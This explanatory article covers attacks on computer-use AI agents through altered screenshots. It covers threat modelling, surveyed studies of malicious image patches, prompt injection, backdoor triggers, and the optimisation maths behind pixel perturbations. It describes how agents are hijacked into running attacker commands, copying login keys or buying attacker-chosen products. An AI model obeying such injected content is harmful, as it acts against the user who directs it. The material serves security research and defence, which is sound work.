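# Attacks on computer-use agents through small changes to what they see

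## How a computer-use agent sees the screen and acts

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer or browser through its screen, mouse, keyboard and commands. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works through it step by step, taking new screenshots as it goes. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone who can change a small part of a screenshot can sometimes take over the agent.

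The simplest example is an altered desktop wallpaper. In a fictional scenario in Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, a user downloads a free picture of a celebrity, sets it as the background and asks an agent to tidy the inbox. The agent instead opens the browser and downloads a file, because someone has changed the picture's pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, to make the agent's model write the attacker's commands. The magazine knew of no real case in 2025, but in *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) got a test agent's model to write harmful commands by giving it a screenshot with an altered background.

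### One turn of the loop

Microsoft's *computer use* guide for developers describes the cycle as a screenshot, an action and another screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues describe it in more detail because an altered image has to survive every stage on its way to the model.

The cycle starts when ordinary software, not the model, captures the screen as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. In the agent that Aichberger and colleagues tested, the screenshot then goes to a screen parser, a program that finds the buttons, icons and pieces of text, draws a numbered box around each, and lists their types, descriptions and positions. Their parser, OmniParser, found 18 elements on the desktop and 62 on a social media page. The developer tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't need a parser, because the model can work from the screenshot alone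 and answer with coordinates.

Models accept images only up to a certain size, so many screenshots must be shrunk first. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, includes sample code that limits the longer edge to 1,568 pixels and the whole image to 1.15 million pixels. A laptop screen of 1,512 by 982 pixels therefore shrinks to 88% of its width and height, about 1,330 by 864. If the model places a click at (665, 432) in the smaller image, the program has to divide by 0.88 and click at about (756, 491) on the real screen. The Gemini models in Google's *Computer use* guide instead give every position on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and the developer's program converts it to the screen's actual dimensions. Resizing complicates an attack because the pixels the attacker changes on the original screen are not the pixels that reach the model. Claude can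 also request a zoomed view of one region at full resolution, so the same icon may reach it at two different scales.

The picture now goes to a vision-language model, which takes text and images and writes text. Aichberger and colleagues count five inputs:

- the user's request
- a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the agent
- a memory of earlier steps
- the parser's list of elements
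- the screenshot with its numbered boxes

The text alone came to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the desktop and 5,200 on the social media page. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, put the model's job into one expression:

P(Aₜ | Oₜ, (Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁), …, (Aₜ₋ₙ, Oₜ₋ₙ), Instruction)

At each step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The observation is a screenshot and, in some agents, a text outline of what is on the screen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the current screen, the last n actions and observations, and the user's instruction. The same screen can therefore lead to different actions on different runs, so a tester learns very little from a single trial. An old screenshot also continues to influence the agent's actions for as long as it stays in the history. This can be a long time,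 since Anthropic advises developers against deleting old screenshots when they use its newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

The model outputs text, usually some reasoning about the screen, a plan and the next action. An action parser extracts the action. In the test agent, which ran in Windows Agent Arena (a test environment for agents on Windows), the parser uses a fixed mapping to turn a line in the expected format into a real keystroke or click. That agent could also write and run its own Python code. Anthropic's tool has 17 named functions for looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard, and Claude may call several in one answer. OpenAI offers developers a similar set of actions, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends that the model write a script instead, so that a single answer can contain loops and conditions. The developer's program runs what the model requested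 and captures the screen again, and the next turn begins.

### A harmless request in three turns

Aichberger and colleagues started their agent at a desktop with no open windows and asked it to summarise the latest content on a social media site. In most runs, the agent reached the site within one to ten steps.

The first screenshot shows the wallpaper, a taskbar and some icons. The parser lists the icons but gives the wallpaper no box, because there is nothing on it to click. The wallpaper still stays in the screenshot and fills most of it. The memory is empty. The model writes that it needs a browser, then writes the command to open one, and the action parser passes the command on.

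In the second screenshot, a browser window covers most of the desktop, and the memory holds a note that the agent has opened it. This time the model writes three actions: clicking the address bar, typing the site's address, and pressing Enter. The program performs them in that order.

The third screenshot shows posts, profile pictures and perhaps an advertisement. The model summarizes the posts and requests no further action. In Anthropic's version of the loop, an answer that requests no action ends the task.

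The user contributed one sentence to this run. Nearly everything in the screenshots came from other people, including whoever made the wallpaper and whoever posted on the site that day. If the wallpaper had carried a working attack, the agent could have issued the attacker's commands on the first turn instead of the command to open the browser.

### Why the design is exposed

Conventional programs keep their instructions separate from the data they work on. A photo viewer, for example, doesn't follow commands contained in a photo unless it has a bug. A vision-language model has no such separation. It computes each next word from the user's request, the system prompt and the screenshot together. Training can teach it to favour the user's words over words in a picture, and Anthropic trains Claude to do so, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes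 follows commands in web pages or images "even when they conflict with your instructions".

Of the five inputs, only the request and the system prompt come wholly from people the agent should obey. The screenshot and the list of elements do not. The parser generates the list from the same pixels, so the words on a fake button can reach the model as text. The memory is also unreliable because it holds the model's notes on earlier screens, so a screen that misleads the model on the second turn can still mislead it on the fifth.

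A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a computer-use agent's output goes to the action parser, which checks the format of a command and not what led the model to write it. OpenAI reminds developers that the status "completed" on an action means only that the model has finished writing it, and that their program still has to carry it out. A person or another program has a last chance to stop a harmful action before the program does so. The Windows test agent had no check at that point and directly executed text in the right format.

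### Agents that also read a page's structure

Some agents depend much less on pixels. Browsers and operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, a text outline of the links, buttons and fields on a page or in a window. Screen readers for blind users rely on it. Playwright, a browser automation project, offers a tool that works from this tree. Each element has a short reference, and the model gives the reference of the button it wants instead of guessing the button's position.

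Anthropic's *Browser use tool* combines the two approaches. Claude reads the tree where the page has a usable one, and uses screenshots and coordinates for content the tree does not describe, such as drawing canvases, embedded video and remote desktops. Anthropic also recommends taking a screenshot whenever images or visual layout matter to the task. For work on a whole desktop, it directs developers to the computer use tool, which uses only screenshots and coordinates.

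An altered image should not affect a model that receives only the tree, because the tree contains no pixels. But the page's author controls much of what the tree contains, so malicious text can reach the model through it as easily as through a screenshot. With one setting, Anthropic's tool also returns elements outside the visible part of the page, where a user watching the screen would not see them. An agent that uses both the tree and screenshots is vulnerable to both attacks, though its developer can reduce the number of screenshots it takes.

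### Basic terms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes and applies to an input to make a model produce the output the attacker wants. For example, an attacker shifts many pixels of a wallpaper by a few brightness steps each so that the model writes a command to open a certain website.

A prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a hostile site. If the agent reads such text from the screenshot, the attack is a visual prompt injection. A person who looks in the right place can usually read an injection, but no one can read a perturbation.

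In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while preparing the attack. For example, an attacker can download Llama 3.2 Vision, whose weights Meta has released, and calculate how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. For example, an attacker might only be able to send pictures to a Claude agent and watch what it does. Aichberger and colleagues' method requires the weights.

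The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack meets a stated criterion. If the criterion is that the model writes the attacker's text, and it does so in three trials out of five, the rate is 60%. Studies that use different criteria can report the same rate for quite different results. Aichberger and colleagues counted a success only when the model's output matched the intended text exactly. Under this criterion, a harmful command with one wrong character counts as a failure, but a match does not prove that the computer carried out the command. End-to-end success means that the harmful change actually occurred in the computer or browser.

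### Agents in use in late 2026

Anthropic sells computer use mainly as a component for developers, who connect Claude models, such as Opus 5.5, to their own virtual machine or container. The developer's program runs every action there.

OpenAI offers similar tools to developers, and its Codex app includes an agent for end users. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* page, the user first gives Codex permission to record a Mac's screen and control its interface, then approves each application. jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026) adds that on Windows, Codex takes over the active desktop. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and the company now directs its users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser.

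Google started with a separate computer-use model in October 2025 and later built the ability into Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*. Google's developer guide now covers browsers, phones and desktops. Google announced the same ability for the Gemini app on the Mac in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*. It launched on 19 November 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States, according to Appleosophy's *Gemini app on Mac gains support for computer use* (2026). GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has been able to operate desktop applications on macOS and Windows since a public preview opened on 1 October (GitHub, 2026). It reads an application's accessible content and visual appearance.

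Gemini on the Mac works in an isolated background window, while Codex on Windows works on the desktop that the user sees. A wallpaper is therefore probably much more likely to appear in Codex's screenshots.

Open agents tend to be built from separate parts. trycua publishes open-source drivers, the software that connects a model to a computer's screen and controls, along with benchmarks for testing agents. The agent in Windows Agent Arena combines OmniParser with Llama 3.2 Vision, which is now an old model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini. When an agent runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and use their own machine to prepare a white-box attack.

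## Who can change what the agent sees, and what they need to know

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can change, what they know and what they want. Anyone securing a computer-use agent should write one before choosing defences, because an attack that works on one agent may be impossible on another.

Suppose a small company uses an agent to buy office supplies. The agent runs on an employee's Windows desktop, reads the order list from a PDF, compares products on one shopping site, and asks a colleague in a chat window when something is unclear. It uses an open-weight model and pays with a card saved in the shop account.

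### Who can write to each part of the screen

The first step is to list who can put something in each region of the agent's usual screens. Aichberger and colleagues suggest wallpapers, social media posts, advertisements and PDFs as carriers for an altered image. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) used product thumbnails and profile photos. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) categorizes six published attacks on web agents, some of which used pop-ups, forum posts, emails or chat messages. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates.

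| Region | Who can write to it | How long it stays in view | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop wallpaper | Whoever made the picture, once the user installs it | Months, whenever no window covers it | The user, who has little reason to inspect it |
| Social media post | Any account holder | Hours or days, until it drops down the feed | Other readers and moderators |
| Advertisement | Anyone who buys a placement | Seconds or minutes per page, while the campaign runs | The advertising network's reviewers |
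| Product thumbnail | Any seller on the site | As long as the listing exists, in changing positions | Moderators and other shoppers |
| Document | Whoever wrote or sent it | While the affected page is open | The recipient, if they also read it |
| Chat message or email | Anyone who can contact the user | While the conversation is open | The recipient |
| Pop-up or whole web page | The site's owner, or someone who has broken into the site | While the agent is on the page | Visitors, and the owner after a break-in |
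| Another app's overlay | A program on the same device | From seconds to as long as the program runs | The user, if they are watching |

Liu, Wang and colleagues divide attackers into a site's owner, who can change anything on a page, and malicious users, who can only post what the site allows. They treat someone who has broken into the site as its owner. They assign one attack, which uses pop-ups, emails and messages, to a malicious user in their table but to the owner in their text. A pop-up normally requires control of the page, while an email requires only the victim's address. Recording access for each region is therefore safer than recording it for each named attack.

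A picture can also stay online for months without ever appearing in the right place on the agent's screen. Aichberger and colleagues put their patch in the centre of the wallpaper and assumed that no icon covered it. On social media, they assumed that the altered post came first in the feed, which an ordinary account holder can't arrange. For *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched twice for "Apple" on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. The same product image appeared in a different position each time, with different products and banners around it. In their tests, patches made with earlier methods rarely worked under such conditions.

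The list should also record which of the agent's inputs each region can reach. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, a malicious forum post can reach an agent through the screenshot, a text list of the page's numbered elements, the accessibility tree and the page's source code. A developer who stops sending screenshots closes only one of these four routes. In another attack they describe, the site's owner adds an almost transparent element to the page to collect personal data. A visitor would probably overlook it, but an agent that reads the source code receives its text in full.

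For the office-supplies agent, some of these regions are easy to deal with. The employee can replace the wallpaper with a plain colour, and a colleague writes the PDF. But every product search shows pictures from sellers nobody at the company knows, so product thumbnails belong at the top of the agent's list.

Attackers usually can't edit the screenshot file itself. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user's own device captures the screenshot, so an outsider has to change something the device will display. Anyone who can edit the file already has some control over the agent's software.

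### What the attacker knows beforehand and controls later

Han and colleagues treat preparing the image and showing it to the agent as separate stages. During preparation, the attacker has the model's weights and the agent's code and can run unlimited experiments on their own machine. In the second stage, the attacker controls only one image on the page and can no longer adjust it. They don't know the user's exact request, where the image will appear, or which number the agent will assign to their product.

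The most important thing for an attacker to know is the model's weights. The papers by Aichberger, Han, Zhang and Wang and their colleagues all assume that the attacker has them, as does *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that many popular agents use open-weight models. This is reasonable for the office-supplies agent, but it doesn't apply to agents that run on Claude or GPT-6.

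Attacks that rely on readable text don't have this requirement. Four of the six attacks that Liu, Wang and colleagues classified require no knowledge of the model, the system prompt or the request. The other two alter pixels. One of those has a version for attackers who lack the weights. They prepare the picture using several publicly available image models instead.

The agent's code helps an attacker because it shows which part of the model's answer the action parser keeps. Anyone can read this code if the agent is open source. Han and colleagues found that when they trained their images to produce the model's full answer, the browser carried out the attacker's click in 70.4% of trials on average across four agents. The figure rose to 91.9% when they trained the images only on the words that determine the action.

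Studies differ in how much the attacker must know about the page layout. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the general look of the site but can't predict where the image will appear. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' study, the attacker owns the page and fixes the image's exact position. The attack worked only at that position. The model wrote the intended text in 11 of 12 trials there and in none of 96 trials across eight shifted positions.

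The attacker also has to guess what users will ask for. Wang and colleagues had a language model read each page's source code and write ten plausible requests. They also made up short histories of random actions, because an attacker can't see what the agent has done before. The guesses didn't need to match users' requests word for word. On one set of blog pages, an agent produced exactly the action the attacker wanted in 98.8% of trials with the guessed requests and 95.7% with rephrased ones.

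An attacker also needs a good idea of which types of monitor their victims use. A monitor's colour profile describes how it should display colours, and in Wang and colleagues' setup, applying this profile changes a page's pixel values before they reach the screenshot. When the researchers calculated a perturbation on the screenshot and added it directly to the page, it never made any of the five models they tested take the intended action. They solved this problem by simulating the conversion. Profiles for many monitors are public, so an attacker doesn't need to own the same monitor as the victim.

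Although the five studies all assume access to the weights, they differ in how much of the screen the attacker controls:

| Study | What the attacker controls when the agent runs | What the attacker must guess or leave to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | A patch of about one-seventh of the screen, in a wallpaper or post | The request, the position of icons and the other posts |
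| Liu, Sun and colleagues | One image of 700 by 500 pixels at a fixed place on their own page | The wording of the request and the agent's earlier steps |
| Han and colleagues | One product image or profile photo | The request, the image's position and its neighbours |
| Zhang and colleagues | One image uploaded by an ordinary user | The request, the agent's earlier steps, and the image's position and surroundings |
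| Wang and colleagues | The whole page, within the area that all target monitors can show | The request, the agent's earlier steps and the user's monitor |

Zhang and colleagues call full control of a website "often unrealistic". Wang and colleagues accept that their attack, which they later renamed WebInject, may not apply to highly trusted sites such as Amazon. But anyone can publish a page, as Liu, Sun and colleagues did on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. Getting an agent to visit the page is harder. An agent that researches software problems and opens whatever a search engine returns could easily end up there. The office-supplies agent uses only one shop, so its owner can give whole-page attacks a low priority unless someone breaks into that shop.

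### What the attacker wants

Security specialists commonly sort harm into three kinds. A loss of confidentiality means someone obtains information they shouldn't have. A loss of integrity means someone changes data or settings without permission, and a loss of availability means a file or service is no longer there when the user needs it.

Liu, Sun and colleagues chose 15 attack goals covering confidentiality, integrity and availability. One confidentiality goal was to make the agent copy a private login key into a folder set aside for the attacker. An integrity goal was to add an unauthorized shortcut to a configuration file. Availability goals included deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. A program checked whether each file or service had actually changed. The copied key stayed on the same computer, so a real thief would need another step to retrieve it.

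Aichberger and colleagues tested a narrower range of goals. One was to fill up the computer's memory, which harms availability. The other was to open a pornographic website, which they say could get an employee fired. An attacker could also send the agent to a site they control and continue the attack from there.

A dishonest seller may only want a sale. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to make the agent choose the attacker's listing over others that would have suited the user. No file or setting changes, and each click looks like normal shopping, but the user ends up with a product that the attacker chose. An agent called SeeAct clicked on the attacker's listing in 90.0% of trials, and in 86.9% it went on to complete the purchase, booking or selection. The attacker only had to influence one decision because the agent was already trying to buy something.

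Other goals require several steps in the right order. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a Reddit account by having the agent change the account's email address. The agent must find the profile page, enter the new address and submit it.

A threat model should connect each of the attacker's goals to something the agent can access. The office-supplies agent can spend money, so the most likely attack is a seller trying to influence which product it chooses. If the agent runs under the employee's Windows account, it can probably also read the employee's files, including many unrelated to office supplies.

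### What "small" can mean

Researchers tend to describe these attacks as small, local or subtle, but they don't always mean the same thing.

An attack can be small in the sense that it covers few pixels, but some published patches are quite large. Aichberger and colleagues' patch covers one-seventh of the screen. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 296,000 pixels, or a square with sides of 544 pixels. Liu, Sun and colleagues' image has 350,000 pixels, about a sixth of the same screen. A product thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels would cover only about 2%.

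Image size probably affects how well an attack works. Han and colleagues' attack succeeded least often on home-service sites, where SeeAct clicked on the attacker's listing in 69% to 80% of trials, depending on the model, compared with about 88% to 98% on the other types of site. The researchers point to the smaller thumbnails there. However, requests on home-service sites also depended more often on details such as a babysitter's experience, so size may not be the only reason.

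An attack can also be small because it changes each pixel only slightly. Researchers usually limit how far each colour value can move on the scale from 0 to 255. With a limit of 16, a red value of 200 can end up anywhere from 184 to 216. Han et al. and Wang et al. used this limit in their main experiments, while Zhang et al. and Liu, Sun et al. allowed about 32.

A stricter limit makes the attack harder. On Han and colleagues' retail tasks, the browser carried out the attacker's click in an average of 98.9% of trials with a limit of 32, 93.8% with 16 and 73.2% with 8. Wang and colleagues say that earlier researchers generally considered changes of up to 16 stealthy. This convention is useful, but people may still notice changes within that limit. The same change may be invisible in a photo of a forest but show up as grain on a plain white background. Wang and colleagues' own attack is small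 only in this sense, since it can change pixels across the whole page.

A prompt injection can be small because it contains little text. Zhang and colleagues mention a single sentence that tells shopping agents to recommend a particular motorcycle regardless of the user's other requirements.

Finally, an attack can be easy to overlook because it resembles something ordinary. One attack in Liu, Wang and colleagues' collection uses a pop-up with a button such as "OK". The pop-up may be large and readable, but people see so many pop-ups that they may not look at it closely.

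These differences affect who can carry out an attack and who can catch it. A seller without technical skills can write a misleading sentence, and a moderator can find it by reading. Creating a perturbation requires the model's weights and a lot of computation, but a moderator who looks at the altered image will probably see only a product photo.

### Triggers planted during training

In all these attacks, the developers trained the model properly, and the attacker looks for an input that makes it go wrong. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead plants a hidden trigger during training. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears on the screen, then does what the attacker trained it to do.

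*VisualTrap* (2025) describes a backdoor in visual grounding, the ability to find the button or text field that matches a description. Models learn this from examples that pair descriptions with screen positions, and the attacker corrupts some of these examples. When the trigger later appears on screen, the model is meant to give the trigger's position instead of the position of the described element. If the user wants to cancel an order and the trigger is on the confirm button, the agent could confirm the order instead. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task in advance, because nearly every task involves finding something to click. *VisualTrap* also describes cases in which the backdoor survives after a developer trains the corrupted model further on clean data.

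The attacker still has to get the trigger onto the screen. *AgentRAE* (2026) presents an attack on phone agents that uses a notification as the trigger. A notification can appear while the agent is using another app, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a particular page.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must be able to tamper with the training data or the model before the victim starts using it. They then don't have to calculate a new perturbation for each screen, and the trigger can be an everyday object, such as the sunglasses earlier researchers used to cause errors in face recognition systems. The threat model should therefore also list who trained the model, who modified it and where the company downloaded it from.

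A company that discovers a backdoor can switch to a clean copy of the model. Switching doesn't help against an adversarial perturbation, which exploits a weakness that every copy shares.

### One success in a million

Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only if the agent comes across the image and runs one of the models the attacker prepared the image for. They still consider the threat serious because of its possible scale. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, they argue, so if agents become equally popular, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of systems.

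The multiplication is correct. With 300 million users, one in a million is 300. But the rate has to include everything that must go right for the attacker:

hijacked users = all users × share who encounter the image × share of those with a matching model × success rate when both conditions hold

Suppose that one in 1,000 of 300 million users encounters the image, or 300,000 people. If one in 100 of them uses a matching model, 3,000 remain, and if the attack works one time in ten, it hijacks 300 agents. These numbers are invented to illustrate what a rate of one in a million could mean in practice.

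The last of these factors may be far too low. One of Aichberger and colleagues' patches made each of the three models it was prepared for write the exact malicious text in at least 90% of trials. At a rate of 90%, the same example gives 2,700 hijacked agents. The trials measured only whether the model wrote the command, so fewer computers may be harmed.

The share of users with a matching model is much less certain. The same patch failed on a fourth model from the same family, which the researchers had not used to prepare it. The image therefore poses a high risk to users of a matching model who encounter it, but may pose almost none to anyone else. If one user in 100,000 has a matching model, the 300,000 people who encounter the image include three possible victims. If nearly everyone uses agents whose weights are secret, and the image doesn't transfer to them, there will be almost no possible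 victims, however popular agents become.

Exposure could be higher than in this example because an attacker can distribute many images and aim advertisements at people who are likely to use agents. Aichberger and colleagues also suggest that a hijacked agent could share the image on social media, where other agents would encounter it and share it again. They left a systematic study of this to future work.

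Their argument is convincing if many people use agents built on the same few open-weight models, or if attackers learn to make images that transfer to closed ones. A large number of users isn't enough on its own. An average over 300 million people is also not very informative for the company with the office-supplies agent, because the company knows which model it uses. If an attacker has prepared a product photo for that model, the company's risk depends on how often the photo turns up in the agent's searches and how reliably it works when it does.

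## How an altered image makes the agent write the attacker's commands

A malicious image patch is a region of the screen whose pixels an attacker has changed so that the agent's model writes commands the attacker has chosen. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues introduced the idea in March 2025 in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*. They presented a revised version of the paper at NeurIPS 2025 under its current title, *MIP against Agent*.

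The attacker runs a copy of the model on their own machine, measures how likely the model is to write the commands when the patch is on the screen, and keeps adjusting the patch's pixels until that likelihood is close to 100%. A person could not decode the commands from the finished patch.

### Two earlier attacks

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) had already used altered pictures to control a model that could act for its user. They imagined a personal assistant with access to email, in which a program carries out any commands in the model's answers. The model they used was LLaVA, which has open weights. One picture made LLaVA answer every question with the same sentence, which directed the user to a malicious website. Another made it write a command that would email the user's words to the attacker.

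Both pictures worked with questions that the researchers hadn't used to prepare them. When each colour value could change by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, LLaVA wrote the fixed sentence exactly in 99% of tests and a usable email command in 90%. With a limit of 4, the rates were 94% and 80%. With a limit of 2, neither attack ever worked. Each fixed-sentence picture took at most 12 hours to prepare on one data-centre graphics card.

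Bailey and colleagues also considered assistants that look at screenshots, where an attacker would control only part of the picture. A square patch that covered 7% of the picture and stayed in one place produced the fixed sentence in 95% of tests but the email command in only 4%. When the patch's position varied, it had to cover about half of the picture to produce the sentence reliably.

Adding text worked less well than altering the image. The researchers used a leading method to search for a string of nonsense words that, when placed after the user's question, would make the model write the same sentence. It succeeded in 13.5% of tests. One likely reason is that an attacker can change a pixel value slightly and check whether the result improves, but can't change a word by such small steps.

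In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked web agents on test versions of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. Most of their experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, as the main model. But some agents also used a captioner, a smaller model with public weights that describes each picture in words for the main model. The researchers altered a product photo so that the captioner wrote a false description, which GPT-4o then read along with the rest of the page. The photo took up less than 5% of the page, and each colour value changed by at most 16.

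The captioner's description included the attacker's text in 92% of cases, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 31%, so GPT-4o apparently disregarded about two-thirds of the corrupted descriptions. A script judged success by checking the final state of the site. The same attack succeeded in 67% of cases against GPT-4V, an older model. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to text from untrusted sources.

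Both models are now long out of date, but attacks through the captioner still matter to anyone building an agent. A seller who wrote the misleading text into a product listing succeeded against GPT-4o in 40% of cases. The altered photo was therefore almost as effective as readable text, and a moderator would have had far more trouble spotting it. Keeping the agent model's weights secret gave little protection because an open model captioned the picture for it. A screen parser that describes icons in words might give attackers a similar opening.

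Aichberger and colleagues designed a patch that makes the main model write the full text of the harmful commands, so the agent doesn't have to read a false description and work out what to do. They report that attacks which only steer an agent towards a goal tend to fail in additional ways. For example, the agent may accept the attacker's goal but write a program that doesn't work.

### The objective in symbols

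The attacker starts with a screenshot s and a target text y, which contains all the harmful commands. They look for a change to the pixels, δ, that solves this problem (in simplified notation):

minimise −log P(y | p, q(s + δ))

where δ belongs to Δ, and g(s + δ) = g(s)

P(y | …) is the probability that the model writes exactly y. The letter p stands for all the text the model receives, including the user's request and the parser's list of elements. The function q shrinks the altered screenshot, with the parser's numbered boxes drawn on it, to the size the model accepts. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and g is the screen parser. The last condition requires the parser to produce the same output for the altered screen as for the original.

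The expression after "minimise" is the loss, a number that measures how unlikely the model is to write y. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to write y and grows as the probability falls, reaching about 4.6 at 1%. A language model writes one token at a time, so the loss for y is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

Developers train models with the same kind of loss, adjusting the model's weights until it predicts the example texts well. The attacker instead adjusts the picture and leaves the weights unchanged.

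### What the change has to survive

An attacker faces several constraints on a real screen that they wouldn't face in a laboratory, where they could alter every pixel as much as they liked. Aichberger and colleagues built each of these constraints into the search.

The attacker controls only a wallpaper or a post, so the change must stay inside one region of the screen. The researchers' screenshots measured 3,239 by 2,159 pixels, and the wallpaper patch measured 1,000 by 1,000, or one-seventh of the screen. The researchers give the same fraction for the image in the social media post, but that image measured 900 by 900 pixels, which is closer to one-ninth.

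Every colour value must also be a whole number from 0 to 255. The search works best with fractions, but a screenshot can't store a value of 200.4, and rounding it to 200 removes the change. An attack that depends on thousands of such fractions could work in the attacker's calculation but fail on the victim's screen. The upper limit also restricts changes to bright colours, since a value of 250 can rise by at most 5.

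The limit on how far each value can move is meant to keep people from noticing the patch. Aichberger and colleagues set it at 25. For the wallpaper, they reduced the limit towards the corners of the patch because a sharp-edged square of grain would stand out against a smooth background. This lowered the average limit to about 3. They cite earlier research to support their claim that changes within 25 are imperceptible. However, 25 is well above the 16 that other researchers usually treat as stealthy, so the claim is more convincing for the faded wallpaper than for the social media image.

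The parser could also interfere with the attack. If it drew a numbered box inside the patch, the box would cover pixels the attacker had chosen. The parser might also mistake the altered pixels for a button and add it to its list. The model would then receive different text from what the attacker had used in the calculation, possibly with new numbers for the other elements.

A parser makes yes-or-no decisions about whether something is a button, and a slight change to a pixel usually doesn't affect them. The attacker therefore can't use the parser to calculate how to adjust the pixels, as they do with the model. Aichberger and colleagues instead treated the parser's output as fixed and checked at regular intervals that it hadn't changed. If a check had failed, their program would have returned to the last valid version of the patch, changed it slightly at random and continued from there.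 No check failed in their experiments, probably because the changes were so small.

Finally, the change has to survive when the agent's software shrinks the screenshot. Suppose the software halves the width and height by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. If the attacker raises two of the pixels by 8 and lowers the other two by 8, the average stays the same and the change disappears, whereas raising all four by 8 preserves the full change. The attacker must therefore shrink the altered screenshot in the same way as the agent each time they test it. Resolution was also critical in a related attack by Wu and colleagues, who had to prepare the photo at a resolution of only 180 pixels.

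### Why tiny changes add up

Changes too slight to notice can control what a model writes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that requires only multiplication.

Imagine a very simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so 8 brightness steps are 8/255, or about 0.03. The picture has 100,000 values, a little fewer than a colour thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.001. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by 8 steps and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change now pushes the score in the same direction:

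100,000 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 3.1

A single pixel value contributes only about 0.00003 to the score, but all of them together can change what the model writes. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the model writes a certain word, an increase of 3.1 multiplies those odds by about 23, which raises a 1% chance to 19%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, changing each value by 8 steps up or down at random would typically move the score by about 0.01, roughly 300 times less than if the attacker chose each direction. This is why ordinary graininess in a photo rarely confuses a model, although an attacker's perturbation that looks the same can.

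Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. They had changed each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, which is easy to see, but people could still read the digits without difficulty. They also trained a more complex network on images with random noise, to see whether it would learn to cope with small changes. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of the altered images, about as many as a network without this training.

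The explanation becomes less reliable for large networks, whose output isn't a simple sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight line from an ordinary image to its altered version. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right about deep networks, the output should change at a nearly constant rate along this line, but the rate changed repeatedly, more often than along a line in a random direction. The toy calculation therefore shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it can't be used to predict how many pixels an attacker must change to control a vision-language model.

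### Step, then project back

In the toy model, the attacker uses the weights to work out which way to move each pixel value. In a real network, the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel value rose slightly. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

The gradient is accurate only for the current picture. After a large change, the best direction for each pixel may be different. The attacker therefore takes a small step, calculates the gradient again, and repeats this many times. After each step, they correct any values that have broken the constraints. This method is known as projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in image classifiers. Adapted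 to an attacker who wants a particular output, one round looks like this:

new δ = Π(δ − α × sign of the gradient)

α is the step size, and the minus sign moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss. The original version has a plus sign because those attackers wanted to raise the loss on the correct answer. The projection Π replaces the result of the step with the nearest change that the constraints allow. Aichberger and colleagues choose step sizes differently but also alternate between stepping and projecting.

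If a pixel's original red value is 200 and the limit is 25, the value can range from 175 to 225. If the search has already raised it to 222 and the next gradient step adds 5, the projection lowers the result from 227 to 225. For an original value of 240, the range is 215 to 255, because color values can't exceed 255. The projection always returns pixels outside the patch to their original values, regardless of the gradient.

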